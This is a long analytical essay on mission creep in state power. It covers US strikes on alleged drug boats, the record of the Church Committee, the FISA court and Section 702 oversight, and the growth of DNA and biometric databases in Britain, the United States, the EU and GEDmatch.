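The designations do not authorize military force, but in September 2025 the armed forces began destroying boats that the administration said were carrying drugs for designated groups. By the end of the year the strikes had killed more than a hundred people. The administration told Congress that the United States was in an armed conflict with the cartels and relied on the president's own constitutional powers. It did not claim that the cartels had aided the 2001 attacks. In October the Senate narrowly rejected a resolution to stop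 the strikes. Many specialists in the law of war called the killings unlawful because drug smuggling is a crime, not an armed attack. The administration answered that the drugs kill tens of thousands of Americans a year, which is the kind of argument that securitization theory describes.

A terrorist designation may not require a clearly defined organization. In November 2025 the State Department designated the Cartel de los Soles a foreign terrorist organization and said that Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, led it. In January 2026 American forces seized Maduro in Caracas and took him to New York to face charges that included narco-terrorism. The revised indictment used the name for a patronage system among corrupt officials and no longer presented the Cartel de los Soles as an organization.

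## What inquiries, audits and courts found about intelligence agencies

The tariffs and the boat strikes were public, and opponents objected at once. Intelligence agencies work in secret, so outsiders usually learn that one has exceeded its mandate from a leak or from an oversight body (a court, committee, inspector or board that checks whether an agency stays within its mandate). An oversight body should detect overreach, do so early, and get the agency to change its behavior. American overseers have published enough since the 1970s for outsiders to judge them on all three.

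### The Church Committee

In December 1974 Seymour Hersh revealed in The New York Times that the CIA, which has no domestic policing role, had spied on Americans who opposed the Vietnam War. A month later the Senate voted 82 to 4 to set up an inquiry under Senator Frank Church. Until then a handful of senior legislators had supervised the agencies and asked them very little. One of them, Leverett Saltonstall, told the Senate in 1956 that CIA officials would answer his questions, but that he would rather not know some things.

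The Church Committee worked until the spring of 1976, interviewed about 800 people and read the agencies' files. Three of the programs it described had moved far from their original targets.

| Program | Agency and years | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| COINTELPRO | FBI, 1956 to 1971 | Disrupted political groups with forged letters, informers and leaks to employers | The FBI's director closed it after burglars stole files and sent them to newspapers |
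| SHAMROCK | Army, then NSA, 1945 to 1975 | Copied international telegrams that three companies handed over | The defense secretary stopped it while Congress was investigating |
| MINARET | NSA, 1967 to 1973 | Searched intercepted messages for names on watch lists | The NSA stopped after the attorney general questioned its legality |

COINTELPRO began with the Communist Party, which the FBI saw as controlled by Moscow. It spread to the Socialist Workers Party, the Ku Klux Klan, civil rights groups and the student left, and headquarters approved 2,370 actions. SHAMROCK began as a search for foreign governments' coded telegrams, but in its last years NSA analysts were reviewing about 150,000 messages a month. MINARET put antiwar and civil rights figures, including Martin Luther King Jr. and Muhammad Ali, on watch lists alongside suspected drug traffickers. Files declassified in 2013 showed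 that the lists had also included Senator Frank Church, who chaired the Senate committee that investigated these programs, and Howard Baker, another member of the committee.

Tom Huston, a former Nixon aide who had drafted a plan for more domestic spying, told the committee that officials running such programs move from the kid with a bomb to the kid with a picket sign, and then to the kid with the opposing candidate's bumper sticker. The programs clearly meet the two-step test for mission creep, because officials justified them by citing foreign threats, then used them on domestic politics without ever asking Congress to approve the change.

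The committee started late, after two of the three programs had ended and others had done some of its work. COINTELPRO ran for 15 years and SHAMROCK for 30 before the public learned of them. The committee's main achievement was to show how far the programs had gone, which gave Congress the votes to build permanent oversight. The Senate set up an intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed in 1977. In 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which created the surveillance court to approve wiretaps.

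The FBI's conduct also changed, though only partly because of the inquiry. The bureau had more than 21,000 domestic security investigations open in 1973 and fewer than 5,000 by early 1976, when the attorney general, Edward Levi, issued rules that required some factual basis for opening one. The change was incomplete. From 1983 to 1985 the FBI investigated the Committee in Solidarity with the People of El Salvador, an American group that opposed US policy there, on a thin suspicion that it supported guerrillas. The investigation spread to the group's chapters across the country and led to no charges. The public learned of it in 1988, when lawyers obtained FBI files through a records request, and the Senate's intelligence committee published its criticism in 1989.

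### A court that hears one side

Under FISA, the government needs a judge's order to wiretap someone in the United States for foreign intelligence. An FBI agent drafts an application that explains why there is probable cause to believe the target is a foreign power or its agent, such as a spy or a member of a terrorist group. The Woods Procedures, which the FBI adopted in 2001, require the agent to keep a file with a document supporting each factual claim. Justice Department lawyers edit the application, a senior official certifies that foreign intelligence is a significant purpose of the wiretap, and the attorney general or a deputy signs it.

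The government's lawyers send the court a draft application about a week in advance. The court's staff attorneys ask questions, and the judge may signal doubts. The government can then add facts, accept limits or withdraw the application. Nobody speaks for the target, who usually never learns of the order. Since 2015 the judges have been able to appoint an outside lawyer when a case raises a new legal question, but they still hear only the government's side on ordinary applications.

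From 1979 to 2012 the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved about 34,000 applications and refused about a dozen, and critics called it a rubber stamp. In 2013 its presiding judge, Reggie Walton, answered that over three months the judges had required substantive changes in 24.4 percent of cases. Later official statistics support him. In 2017 the court received 1,614 applications. It granted 1,147 without changes, modified 391, denied 50 in part and denied 26 in full. Denials rose partly because the new count includes applications that the government withdrew after a judge indicated that they would be denied.

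A strict court and a lazy one can both have a high approval rate. Suppose agents want to wiretap 1,000 people and have no good grounds for 100 of them. If the Justice Department's lawyers weed out 95 of those, the court sees 905 applications, and a judge who never makes a mistake approves 900, or 99.4 percent. If the lawyers weed out none and the judge approves 994 of the 1,000 with little scrutiny, the rate is the same. Ordinary courts refuse delayed-notice warrants just as rarely, so their approval rate is equally ambiguous. Telling a strict court from a lazy one requires comparing the applications with the facts.

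### What the judges did not know

In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, reported on four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had approved all four between October 2016 and June 2017. Horowitz found seventeen significant errors and omissions, including the FBI's failure to tell the court that Page had been an approved contact of another US agency, which made some of his meetings with Russians look less suspicious. An FBI lawyer had altered an email about this and later pleaded guilty. Horowitz found no documentary or testimonial evidence that political bias had led the FBI to open the investigation, but William Barr, then attorney general, disputed that conclusion.

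The overreach therefore went undiscovered for about three years, until an inspector with access to the FBI's files found it. The judges could not have found it themselves, because they saw only what the FBI chose to show them.

Horowitz then checked whether the Page case was unusual. His auditors picked 29 applications from eight field offices and looked at the Woods files. The FBI could not produce files for four of them. The other 25 applications all contained errors or unsupported statements, about twenty each on average and about 65 in one case. The Justice Department and the FBI later reviewed the 29 applications and told the court of 209 errors, four of which they considered material.

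Worthy News' *FBI can't back up claims in dozens of surveillance applications* reported Horowitz's final 2021 count of at least 183 cases in which the Woods file was missing, destroyed or incomplete. The headline overstates this finding, because a missing file does not show that the facts were wrong, and the 183 cases came from more than 7,000 applications. But the Woods Procedures only check whether the claims in an application have support, so they would not have caught the worst problem in the Page case, which was that the FBI left information out.

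*The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, an opinion newsletter by Locke Step, defends the court against critics of warrants who cite the Page case as proof that a judge's approval is worthless. It rightly argues that the inspector could count the errors only because an agent had sworn to a written application. An order from a badly informed judge is a weak safeguard beforehand, but the paperwork it requires gives an inspector something to check afterwards.

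### Foreign targets and American messages

Section 702 of FISA, which Congress added in 2008, allows surveillance without individual court orders. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence may target foreigners whom they reasonably believe to be abroad, and American internet and telephone companies must hand over the communications. The surveillance court reviews the categories of intelligence and the procedures once a year but does not approve each target. When a target and an American write to each other, the government stores the American's messages too.

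The FBI receives only part of this material. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) reports that this part came from about 3.67 percent of targets in 2024. FBI agents can search it for an American's name, phone number or email address. Each search must be intended to find foreign intelligence, be based on specific facts that make finding it reasonably likely, and be no broader than necessary. Until 2024 the FBI could also search for evidence of ordinary crimes, which no other agency could do.

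For several years the Justice Department's lawyers audited the FBI's searches and found no significant problems. From about 2016 they found more and more improper searches, many of them in "batch jobs", which run thousands of names on a single justification. In 2018 the surveillance court ruled that the FBI's procedures, as practiced, violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches. The government appealed and lost, but according to Lawfare the appeals court held only that the FBI had failed to keep the records the law required, and left the other questions undecided.

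The FBI then made its staff choose a justification from a menu before they could read results about an American, but the problems continued. In 2020 and 2021 its staff searched for a group of people arrested during the protests after a police officer killed George Floyd, people suspected of joining the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The analyst who searched for the donors believed that foreigners were trying to influence the campaign, but the Justice Department's lawyers concluded that only eight of the search terms were sufficiently connected to such activity. As in COINTELPRO, an effort that began with a foreign threat extended to domestic politics.

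To limit the use of surveillance data in ordinary criminal investigations, Congress required the FBI from 2018 to get a court order before reading the results of certain searches made only to find evidence of a crime. The FBI never applied for one, although the Justice Department reported several violations of the rule. When the FBI claimed that it had made no such searches about Americans in three months, the court wrote that the claim "strains credulity".

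### Where the figure of 278,000 comes from

Critics often say that the FBI illegally searched Section 702 data for Americans 278,000 times. The number comes from a surveillance court opinion that Judge Rudolph Contreras signed on 21 April 2022. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence published a redacted version on 19 May 2023, according to its notice, *Release of Documents Related to the 2021 FISA Section 702 Certification* (2023). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse notes that the government produced the count when it evaluated the FBI's searches.

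Lawfare's *FISA Court’s Section 702 Opinion and Memo, Explained* quotes a passage that refers to more than 278,000 improper searches of "raw FISA-acquired information". That category includes both Section 702 data and messages from wiretaps that a judge approved individually, which the FBI stored in one system. The figure counts searches, not people, and one bad decision about a batch could add thousands. It also doesn't show how many searches were deliberate. Until 2021 the FBI's systems included Section 702 data by default, and some staff searched it without knowing.

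Two audits by the FBI's own Office of Internal Auditing give a better measure of how often the bureau broke its rules. In a sample of 2,159 searches from April 2020 to March 2021, 82 percent met the legal standard, and in a sample of 558 from July 2021 to March 2022, 96 percent did. Nearly one in five searches in the first sample was improper, which is a serious failure.

### Fewer searches

Between the two samples, the FBI changed its software. From the summer of 2021, searches excluded Section 702 data unless the user chose to include it, and a lawyer had to approve large batches of searches in advance. The number of searches for Americans then fell sharply.

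| Twelve months to November | FBI searches for Americans in Section 702 data |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |

One investigation into foreign hackers accounts for most of the 2021 jump in FBI searches for Americans' information in Section 702 surveillance data, so 2020 is the fairer starting point. The number of searches still fell by 86 percent between 2020 and 2022. Changing a default setting and requiring a lawyer's approval reduced searches much more than three years of court criticism, new guidance and training had.

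In April 2024 Congress renewed Section 702 for two years in the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act. The House had rejected, in a 212–212 tie, an amendment requiring a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' communications. The Act required an FBI supervisor or lawyer to approve each such search, banned almost all searches made only to find evidence of a crime, and ordered the Justice Department to audit every search for an American. It also widened the program's purpose by adding international drug trafficking to the definition of foreign intelligence. The court approved the government's request for a counternarcotics certification in April 2025, according to ODNI. Congress voted for this expansion openly, so it was a new mandate rather than mission creep.

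The inspector general's October 2025 review covers the Act's first year. Justice Department lawyers examined 9,089 searches for Americans and found 127 improper, a compliance rate of 98.6 percent. Of the 127, 68 failed the legal standard, including 37 because someone mistyped a search term and 18 because the user lacked enough facts. Most of the other 59 lacked a required approval. The review supports the view that the mass searches of 2020 and 2021 have stopped.

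But the inspector general relied on the department's judgments and did not check individual searches, and one year is a short test. The FBI's deputy director must personally approve searches about politicians and journalists, and Dan Bongino, who then held the post, declined an interview. The inspector general asked the FBI to record refused requests as well as approved ones. The FBI said this would use resources without protecting anyone's privacy. Without that record, outsiders can't tell how often the deputy director refuses requests, and the court's approval rate is ambiguous in the same way.

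Some FBI and Justice Department officials told the inspector general they worried that the rules might now be leading staff to skip searches they ought to run, because the forms are long, the audits are tiring, and people can lose their access after repeated mistakes, a penalty some call "FISA jail". None of the interviewees who run searches said they were reluctant to do so themselves. Nobody has studied whether the FBI has missed a threat as a result of skipped searches.

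### The searches that nobody logged

The audits could examine only the searches that the FBI's system recorded. The system had a filter that let users narrow their results to a target's messages with a particular correspondent, but it kept no record of the filter's use. In August 2024 the Justice Department's lawyers learned of the filter and concluded that using it was a new search, which needed its own approval and written reason if the correspondent was American. They thought most of these searches would have met the legal standard, because each one only narrowed a search that had already met it, but they had no data to check. The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025 and later brought back a version that logs each use.

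The 98.6 percent therefore applies only to searches that the FBI had labeled correctly. Similarly, GAO (2026), Congress's audit office, found that the FBI relies on staff to report their own violations of the rules on assessments, a low-level kind of inquiry. The FBI said this probably misses some violations.

The surveillance court considered the filters again in its annual review and issued a ruling on 17 March 2026, which the government has not published. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, which draws on reporting by Wired and The New York Times, the court objected to filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the approvals and records that the 2024 law requires. It held that narrowing results to one American's messages amounted to searching for that person, and ordered the agencies to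 rebuild the filters. It also authorized another year of collection. The Justice Department was reportedly appealing.

The government missed the 13 September deadline that federal law set for releasing the ruling or a summary of its legal conclusions. In October Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff accused the administration of hiding the ruling while it asked Congress to renew Section 702. ODNI's fact sheet *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, dated eight days after the ruling, gave the FBI's compliance rate as 98.9 percent. Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, argues that the agencies could keep such searches out of both the audits and the annual count by not treating them as searches. In the version carried by Homeland Security News Wire, he contrasts this with FBI director Kash Patel's claim that the bureau's searches were more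 than 99 percent compliant. Laperruque is a critic of the program, and the opinion itself could show that the problem was larger or smaller than the press reports suggest, but Congress cannot debate it in public while it stays secret.

### A lapse that stopped nothing

Congress let Section 702 expire on 12 June 2026, for reasons that had little to do with the filters. In April the House had voted 235 to 191 to renew it until 2029. On 5 June a procedural vote on the bill failed in the Senate by 47 to 52, with seven Republicans joining the Democrats (CBS News, *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears*, 2026). The last attempt, a short extension, failed in the House on 11 June by 198 votes to 218 (Roll Call, *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*, 2026). Democrats had refused to support any extension while Bill Pulte, a housing regulator, was acting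 director of national intelligence. Nineteen Republicans also voted no, which Locke Step attributes to the lack of a warrant requirement.

Collection under Section 702 continued after the lapse because the March ruling authorized it until 17 March 2027. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* cites testimony by Jay Clayton, now the director of national intelligence, that the lapse had caused no substantial fall in the number of messages collected. He still wanted a quick renewal, in case companies started refusing to cooperate. A sunset clause that lets existing authorizations continue gives Congress a deadline but doesn't end the power on the date in the statute.

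In the second half of November 2026 Congress had still not renewed the law, though the attorney general and the heads of the intelligence agencies had asked it to act by 9 December. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate's intelligence committee, said the only way to renew it that year was to attach it to a larger bill, and some senators favored the annual defense bill. Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public* reported that more than two dozen groups, including the ACLU, opposed this in a letter. If renewal were part of the defense bill, legislators who wanted a warrant requirement would have to vote against the whole defense budget to get one. France's parliament had a similar problem when it could vote on the state of emergency only as a whole.

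### A privacy board without a quorum

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which found in 2014 that the bulk phone-records program had little value and no legal basis, has been unable to act for much of its existence. Congress made it an independent agency in 2007, but it had no working membership until 2012 and no full-time chair until days before Snowden's first leak in 2013. It lacked a quorum again for most of 2017 and 2018. In a September 2023 report on Section 702, its majority recommended that the FBI get the surveillance court's approval before reading the results of searches for Americans, but Congress did not adopt this.

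In January 2025 the White House dismissed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. That left one member, and the board needs three to adopt a report, so a president can block its reports by leaving seats empty. Two of the dismissed members sued. In May 2025 Judge Walton, who had defended the surveillance court's record, ruled that the dismissals were illegal because members whom the president can fire at will cannot check the executive branch. The government argued that the statute doesn't explicitly protect members from removal and that the Constitution gives the president control of executive agencies. An appeals court put Walton's ruling on hold that summer.

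### Police patrols and fire alarms

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two ways for legislators to supervise an agency. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators or their staff examine a sample of the agency's work to look for violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, they give citizens and interest groups the information and legal rights to complain, and step in when somebody does. McCubbins and Schwartz thought legislators were sensible to prefer fire alarms, because on patrol they would spend most of their time on conduct that no voter minds, while people who raise an alarm are grateful for help.

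Congress can't rely on complaints to uncover abuses by intelligence agencies, because secrecy keeps the people affected from knowing about them. A farmer who loses a subsidy knows it and can call his representative, but a campaign donor whose name an analyst typed into a database never finds out. The disclosures that did occur came from burglars in 1971, a records request in 1988 and Snowden in 2013. Legislators would otherwise have to look for abuses themselves, and political scientist Amy Zegart argues in *Eyes on Spies* (2011) that they have little reason to do so. Few voters choose a candidate because of intelligence oversight, and no large industry or mass membership group lobbies for it. Members need years to learn how the agencies work, yet House rules limit how long most of them can stay on the intelligence committee. Other committees control much of the money. On her account, weak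 oversight is a rational choice by legislators, so a new scandal or a better chairman will improve it only temporarily.

Loch Johnson, a political scientist who worked for the Church Committee, gives more weight to events and individuals. He says overseers mostly neglect routine monitoring until a scandal prompts them to act, and then some members work hard at it for years without any electoral reward. Wyden fits this description. He has pressed intelligence officials since before Snowden's disclosures, and in April 2026 he warned the Senate about the unpublished ruling. Incentives can also change when legislators become targets. After the FBI had searched for members of Congress, the 2024 law required it to notify them promptly of any such search. No other American received this protection, as Zegart's theory would predict.

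Congress can also order others to monitor the agencies, as the record of Section 702 shows. The Justice Department's lawyers detected the rise in improper searches within about two years and reported it to a court that could withhold approval, which led the FBI to change its software. This was much faster than in the Church Committee's cases, although the comparison covers only overreach that was eventually found. This kind of review becomes harder as the number of searches grows. In the first year of the 2024 law, the lawyers could read every search labeled as being about an American because there were only 9,089. At the 2021 volume, they would have had roughly 300 times as many to read. In 2023, when the lawyers were still reviewing only a sample of the FBI's searches, the surveillance court cautioned that serious violations might have gone undetected as a result.

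## The growth of DNA and biometric databases

A DNA database grows in size when it covers more people, and in purpose when officials are allowed to take DNA from new kinds of people or search the data for new reasons. Only growth in purpose can be mission creep, and it can happen even while a database is shrinking. Researchers can tell the two apart by comparing the database sizes that governments have published for decades with the laws that legislatures have usually had to pass to add a new group of people.

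Police databases store DNA profiles, which are short strings of numbers that identify a person but reveal little else. The cheek swab used to make a profile contains the person's whole genome.

### Britain's database up to 2008

Britain set up the world's first national DNA database in 1995. Police could sample anyone they charged with a recordable offense, which roughly means one that can lead to prison. They had to destroy the sample if the person was cleared, but often failed to. In 2000 appeal judges had to decide whether prosecutors in a rape case and a murder case could use matches to profiles that the police should have destroyed. Parliament responded in 2001 by letting police keep the DNA of people who had been cleared, including profiles they had kept unlawfully. From 2004 police could also take DNA from anyone they arrested for a recordable offense and keep it indefinitely.

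Under the two-step test, the unlawful retention was mission creep. Parliament approved it afterwards, much as member states approved the WHO's conduct during SARS. Sampling on arrest was a new mandate because Parliament voted for it openly. By March 2008 the database held about 5 million profiles.

### S and Marper, and the deletions

In January 2001 police in South Yorkshire arrested an eleven-year-old boy, whom the courts called S, and charged him with attempted robbery. In March they arrested Michael Marper and charged him with harassing his partner. A court acquitted S that June, and prosecutors dropped the case against Marper after the couple reconciled. Both asked the police to destroy their fingerprints and DNA, and the police refused.

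The European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously in December 2008 against Britain's power to keep unconvicted people's DNA indefinitely. It objected to the "blanket and indiscriminate" nature of the power, which applied whatever the person's age or the seriousness of the offense. The British government argued that the retained profiles of about 8,500 unconvicted people had matched evidence from almost 14,000 offenses, including more than 100 murders. The judges answered that these figures didn't show how many matches had led to convictions, or how many of those convictions had depended on keeping the DNA indefinitely.

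The ruling alone did not shrink the database, which grew for another four years. The Labour government's response, passed in 2010, would have let police keep unconvicted adults' profiles for six years. But Labour lost power a month later and the new coalition never brought those rules into force. It chose to copy Scotland, which already deleted most unconvicted people's DNA, as BBC News' *DNA profiles to be deleted from police database* (2011) reported. Its Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 lets police keep profiles as follows:

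| Person | How long police may keep the profile |
|---|---|
| Adult convicted of any recordable offense | Indefinitely |
| Charged with a serious offense but not convicted | Three years, and a court may add two |
| Arrested for a serious offense but not charged | Not at all, unless a commissioner approves three years |
| Arrested or charged over a minor offense but not convicted | Not at all, after one search against unsolved crimes |

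According to the National DNA Database Strategy Board (2013), officials deleted 1,766,000 profiles from the database in four phases. The first 504,000 no longer matched any record on the police computer, because until 2005 police had deleted the records of arrests that led to no conviction but kept the DNA profiles. Another 632,000 belonged to people who had been arrested once and faced no further action. Of the total, 480,000 were children's profiles, according to the written statement to Parliament by Brokenshire (2013), *Protection of Freedoms Act implementation and National DNA Database annual report*.

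The political change would probably have achieved less without new software. Before the Act took effect, each police force decided whether to delete samples, and Silicon UK reported a campaign group's finding that Suffolk's force had collected 17,465 samples over almost three years and deleted four. Now the police computer calculates an expiry date for each profile from the person's arrest history and triggers its deletion on that date. Each record in effect has its own sunset clause, so no one has to side with either the person or the police for it to be deleted.

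The government also destroyed 7,753,000 samples, including those of convicted people, and new samples must normally be destroyed within six months. Skinner and Wienroth's *Was this an ending?* calls this destruction an exceptional erasure. A later parliament could quickly repeal the retention rules, but it could recover the genomes only by finding and swabbing millions of people again.

### What the deletions left alone

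By March 2025 the database held 7,404,888 profiles, more than its peak of 7,178,359 just before the deletions, according to the Forensic Information Databases Strategy Board (2025). Most of this growth is consistent with the reform, because police keep convicted adults' profiles for life and the total tends to rise even if nobody breaks the rules. Duplicates also inflate the total, since police sample some people twice. The board estimates that the 2025 profiles came from about 6.15 million people. If 11.6 percent of profiles were duplicates at the peak, as in March 2013, those profiles came from about 6.35 million people, slightly more than in 2025.

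The database's purpose widened in 2012, even as officials prepared to shrink it. That August, a change to police regulations let forces check job applicants against it, and more than 1,200 searches in the first year produced 35 matches.

Familial searching, another new use, has remained rare. When police find no direct match, they look for people with similar profiles, who may be close relatives of the offender. Anyone on the database can therefore lead police to parents, children and siblings who were never arrested. Police ran 33 familial searches in 2012–13 and 39 in 2024–25. They use them only for the most serious crimes, and the board has to approve each one. Case-by-case approval seems to have kept this use narrow for two decades.

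The 2012 Act also lets police keep some unconvicted people's DNA on national security grounds, subject to review by the new commissioner, and it doesn't cover photographs taken in custody. The High Court ruled in 2012 that London's police were unlawfully keeping unconvicted people's photographs. Police across the country nevertheless went on building a collection of many millions of images that facial recognition software can search. In 2017 the government gave unconvicted people only a right to ask for their images to be deleted.

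### America's database adds new groups

The FBI's Combined DNA Index System (CODIS), which stores and compares DNA profiles, grew as lawmakers expanded the groups of people whose DNA could be collected. Congress authorized a national index in 1994, when most states that collected DNA took it from people convicted of violent or sexual crimes. In 2000 Congress required DNA samples from federal offenders convicted of similar crimes. The PATRIOT Act added terrorism offenses and all other crimes of violence in 2001, and a 2004 law added every federal felony. The DNA Fingerprint Act of 2005 extended sampling to people arrested by federal agents and to foreigners detained under federal authority. More than half the states now sample at least some of the people they arrest.

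In *Maryland v. King* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that taking a DNA sample by cheek swab from someone arrested for a serious crime is a reasonable booking procedure, like fingerprinting. Police had arrested Alonzo King in 2009 for threatening people with a shotgun, and his DNA matched evidence from a 2003 rape. Justice Antonin Scalia's dissent pointed out that the police already knew who King was and that the match took almost four months. He argued that the purpose was to solve old crimes, and that the Constitution doesn't allow police to search people for that purpose without grounds for suspicion.

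The dispute over purpose is sharper for immigration detainees, whom the government often accuses of no crime. The Department of Homeland Security could exempt many of them from DNA collection until April 2020, when a Justice Department rule removing that exemption took effect. *Raiding the Genome*, a 2024 report by Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy and Technology that the center has since updated, found that the CODIS index for detainees grew from 23,212 profiles in August 2016 to 3,345,692 in December 2025, with 995,123 added in 2025 alone. Detainee profiles make up more than 17 percent of the larger index labeled "Offender", which police across the country search.

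Congress openly authorized the sampling of detained foreigners in 2005, in a bill that renewed the Violence Against Women Act, but officials made little use of the power for 15 years, and the number of records grew substantially only from 2020. Because Congress had already authorized the sampling, the 2020 rule is not mission creep by the two-step test. Its legality is still disputed. Lawfare's *The Department of Homeland Security Is Unlawfully Collecting DNA* argues that the collection is unlawful, and Biometric Update's *Immigration enforcement drives surge in FBI DNA database* quotes an immigration agency lawyer who wrote in March 2025 that the "primary purpose" of the authority was a national database for solving crimes. That purpose is much closer to Scalia's description of DNA sampling than to the booking procedure that the Supreme Court approved.

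Some of the collection went beyond these rules. DHS had said that routine sampling applied to people aged 14 to 79, but border officials sent the FBI DNA profiles of 492 children under 14 between January 2025 and January 2026, including a four-year-old. They also sent the DNA of roughly 2,000 US citizens between 2020 and 2024, according to Reason (2025). In *Raiding the U.S. Citizen Genome* (2025), the Georgetown center says that some of these citizens had not been arrested or charged, and that if the border agency's data are right, the government regularly exceeds its legal authority. Taking citizens' DNA is the clearest case of creep in the American DNA database, because the power to sample detainees covers only foreigners.

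In November 2025 DHS proposed a further expansion that would require anyone connected with an application for an immigration benefit, including a citizen who sponsors a relative, to submit biometrics at any age unless the department exempted them. ExecutiveGov's *USCIS Proposes Major Expansion in Biometrics Collection for Immigration Processing* (2025) lists the department's reasons, including preventing fraud and trafficking. EPIC's *Collection and Use of Biometrics by U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services* (2026), a privacy group's response, notes that the rule would also cover the reuse of biometrics and expand the testing, use and storage of DNA. DHS had proposed a similar rule in September 2020, which the Biden administration withdrew the following year. In July 2026 the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS proposes rule to expand collection and use of biometrics by USCIS*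 (2025) still listed the 2025 rule as a proposal.

### Europe's asylum database

In 2003, the European Union began collecting asylum seekers' fingerprints in a database called Eurodac. Its only purpose was to help decide which member state should handle a claim, usually the one where the person first entered the EU. A regulation adopted in 2013 let national police forces and Europol, the EU's police agency, search it to investigate terrorism and other serious crimes. They had to check their own databases first and have reasonable grounds to think a search would help in a specific case.

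A further regulation in 2024, due to apply from June 2026, added facial images and copies of identity documents and lowered the minimum age from 14 to 6. It also made Eurodac a tool for managing migration more generally, for example by tracking people whom governments want to deport. The European Parliament and the member states' governments approved each change, so each was a new mandate. The asylum seekers had no vote and could not have withheld their fingerprints.

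Eurodac, the EU's asylum fingerprint database, fits the theory that existing databases tend to acquire new uses. Fingerprints stored to show where someone first claimed asylum can identify a burglar equally well, so police need only permission to search them. Legislators find it hard to refuse when a stored record might identify a murderer. Eurodac's original purpose limitation was binding, but later legislators were able to replace it because it was ordinary legislation, and they did.

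### Cousins in a genealogy database

Two amateur genealogists started GEDmatch, an American website, in 2010 so that people could upload results from consumer DNA tests and find relatives. In 2018 investigators in California uploaded a profile made from old crime-scene evidence and found distant cousins of the Golden State Killer, who had committed at least 13 murders in the 1970s and 1980s. Genealogists built family trees from those cousins until they reached Joseph DeAngelo, a former police officer, and a fresh sample of his DNA matched the evidence. He pleaded guilty in 2020. The site's owners learned of the search only after his arrest.

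The genealogy site GEDmatch told users that police could search it in cases of murder and sexual assault. Within months it made an exception for a violent assault on an elderly woman in a Utah church, and the search led police to a teenager. Many users objected because the terms hadn't covered other kinds of assault. In May 2019 GEDmatch widened its definition of violent crime but excluded all users from police searches unless they opted in.

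A DNA database that covers a small share of the population can reach most people through their relatives. If someone has 190 third cousins and 2 percent of the population is in the database, the chance that at least one of those cousins is in it is 1 − 0.98^190, or about 98 percent. GEDmatch had about 1.3 million profiles in 2019, and if they had been spread evenly among 330 million Americans, the chance would have been 53 percent. By that November about 185,000 users had opted in, which cuts the chance to 10 percent. As with the FBI's search software, changing the default made a large difference. Consent has limits, though, because a user who opts in exposes hundreds of relatives who never joined.

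GEDmatch's opt-in setting did not always protect users who had not opted in. In 2019 a Florida judge gave a detective a warrant to search the whole database, including those users, and in 2023 The Intercept reported that some genealogists had used a loophole to see excluded users. The federal Justice Department's 2019 policy generally limits such searches to murders, sexual crimes and unidentified remains, after a CODIS search has failed. A 2021 Maryland law requires a judge's approval and confines the searches to serious crimes. Investigators were already using the method when these rules were adopted, and neither rule binds police forces in other states.

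### How many crimes the databases solve

Supporters of DNA databases usually cite murders and rapes, which account for a small share of matches in Britain. In 2024–25, routine searches matched 20,410 crime-scene profiles to a person on the database. Burglaries produced 42 percent of these matches, while murders and attempted murders produced 460 and rapes 529. Matches covered 0.3 percent of all recorded crime but 26 percent of homicides and attempted homicides. In Indiana, burglary and theft similarly account for 5,665 of the 10,512 cases in which CODIS linked a suspect, according to the Indiana State Police's *Combined DNA Index System (CODIS) Statistics* (2026).

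A match also does not always solve the crime. In a pilot study of some British forces, police counted the crime as detected after 28.3 percent of matches. In 53.1 percent there was too little evidence, and in 12.1 percent the person had a legitimate reason to have been at the scene. The FBI uses a looser measure, "investigations aided", which its *NDIS Statistics* (2012) defines as cases in which CODIS "added value to the investigative process", so it covers both arrests and weak leads.

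British ministers used match counts to argue that the deletions had not made the database less effective. The National DNA Database Strategy Board (2014) reported 6,275 matches from April to June 2014, against 6,281 in the same months of 2013, "when the old system for retaining DNA was in effect". But officials had already deleted more than a million profiles by the end of April 2013, which weakens the comparison. The annual match rate, which is better evidence, was 61.1 percent in 2011–12, before the deletions, and 61.9 percent in 2013–14, although the database had lost about a quarter of its profiles. The rate had been rising for years, so it might have risen faster without the deletions, and police still run one DNA search on everyone they arrest. But if police had been solving many crimes with the deleted profiles, the rate should have dropped.

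Pryor, Ranka and colleagues (2025), in *National and State-Level Datasets of United States Forensic DNA Databases 2001–2025*, rebuilt the FBI's DNA database counts from archived web pages and checked them against earlier publications. Adding the latest totals from ISHI News' *CODIS and NDIS Update 2026* (2026) allows a comparison between growth in the number of people in the databases and growth in crime-scene evidence.

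| Date | Offenders and arrestees | Crime-scene profiles | Investigations aided so far | Aided per crime-scene profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | 0.44 million | 21,625 | 1,573 | 0.07 |
| December 2008 | 6.5 million | 248,943 | 81,955 | 0.33 |
| December 2012 | 11.4 million | 446,689 | 190,560 | 0.43 |
| October 2021 | 19.4 million | 1,144,255 | 587,773 | 0.51 |
| 2026 | 26.5 million | 1.48 million | 776,000 | 0.52 |

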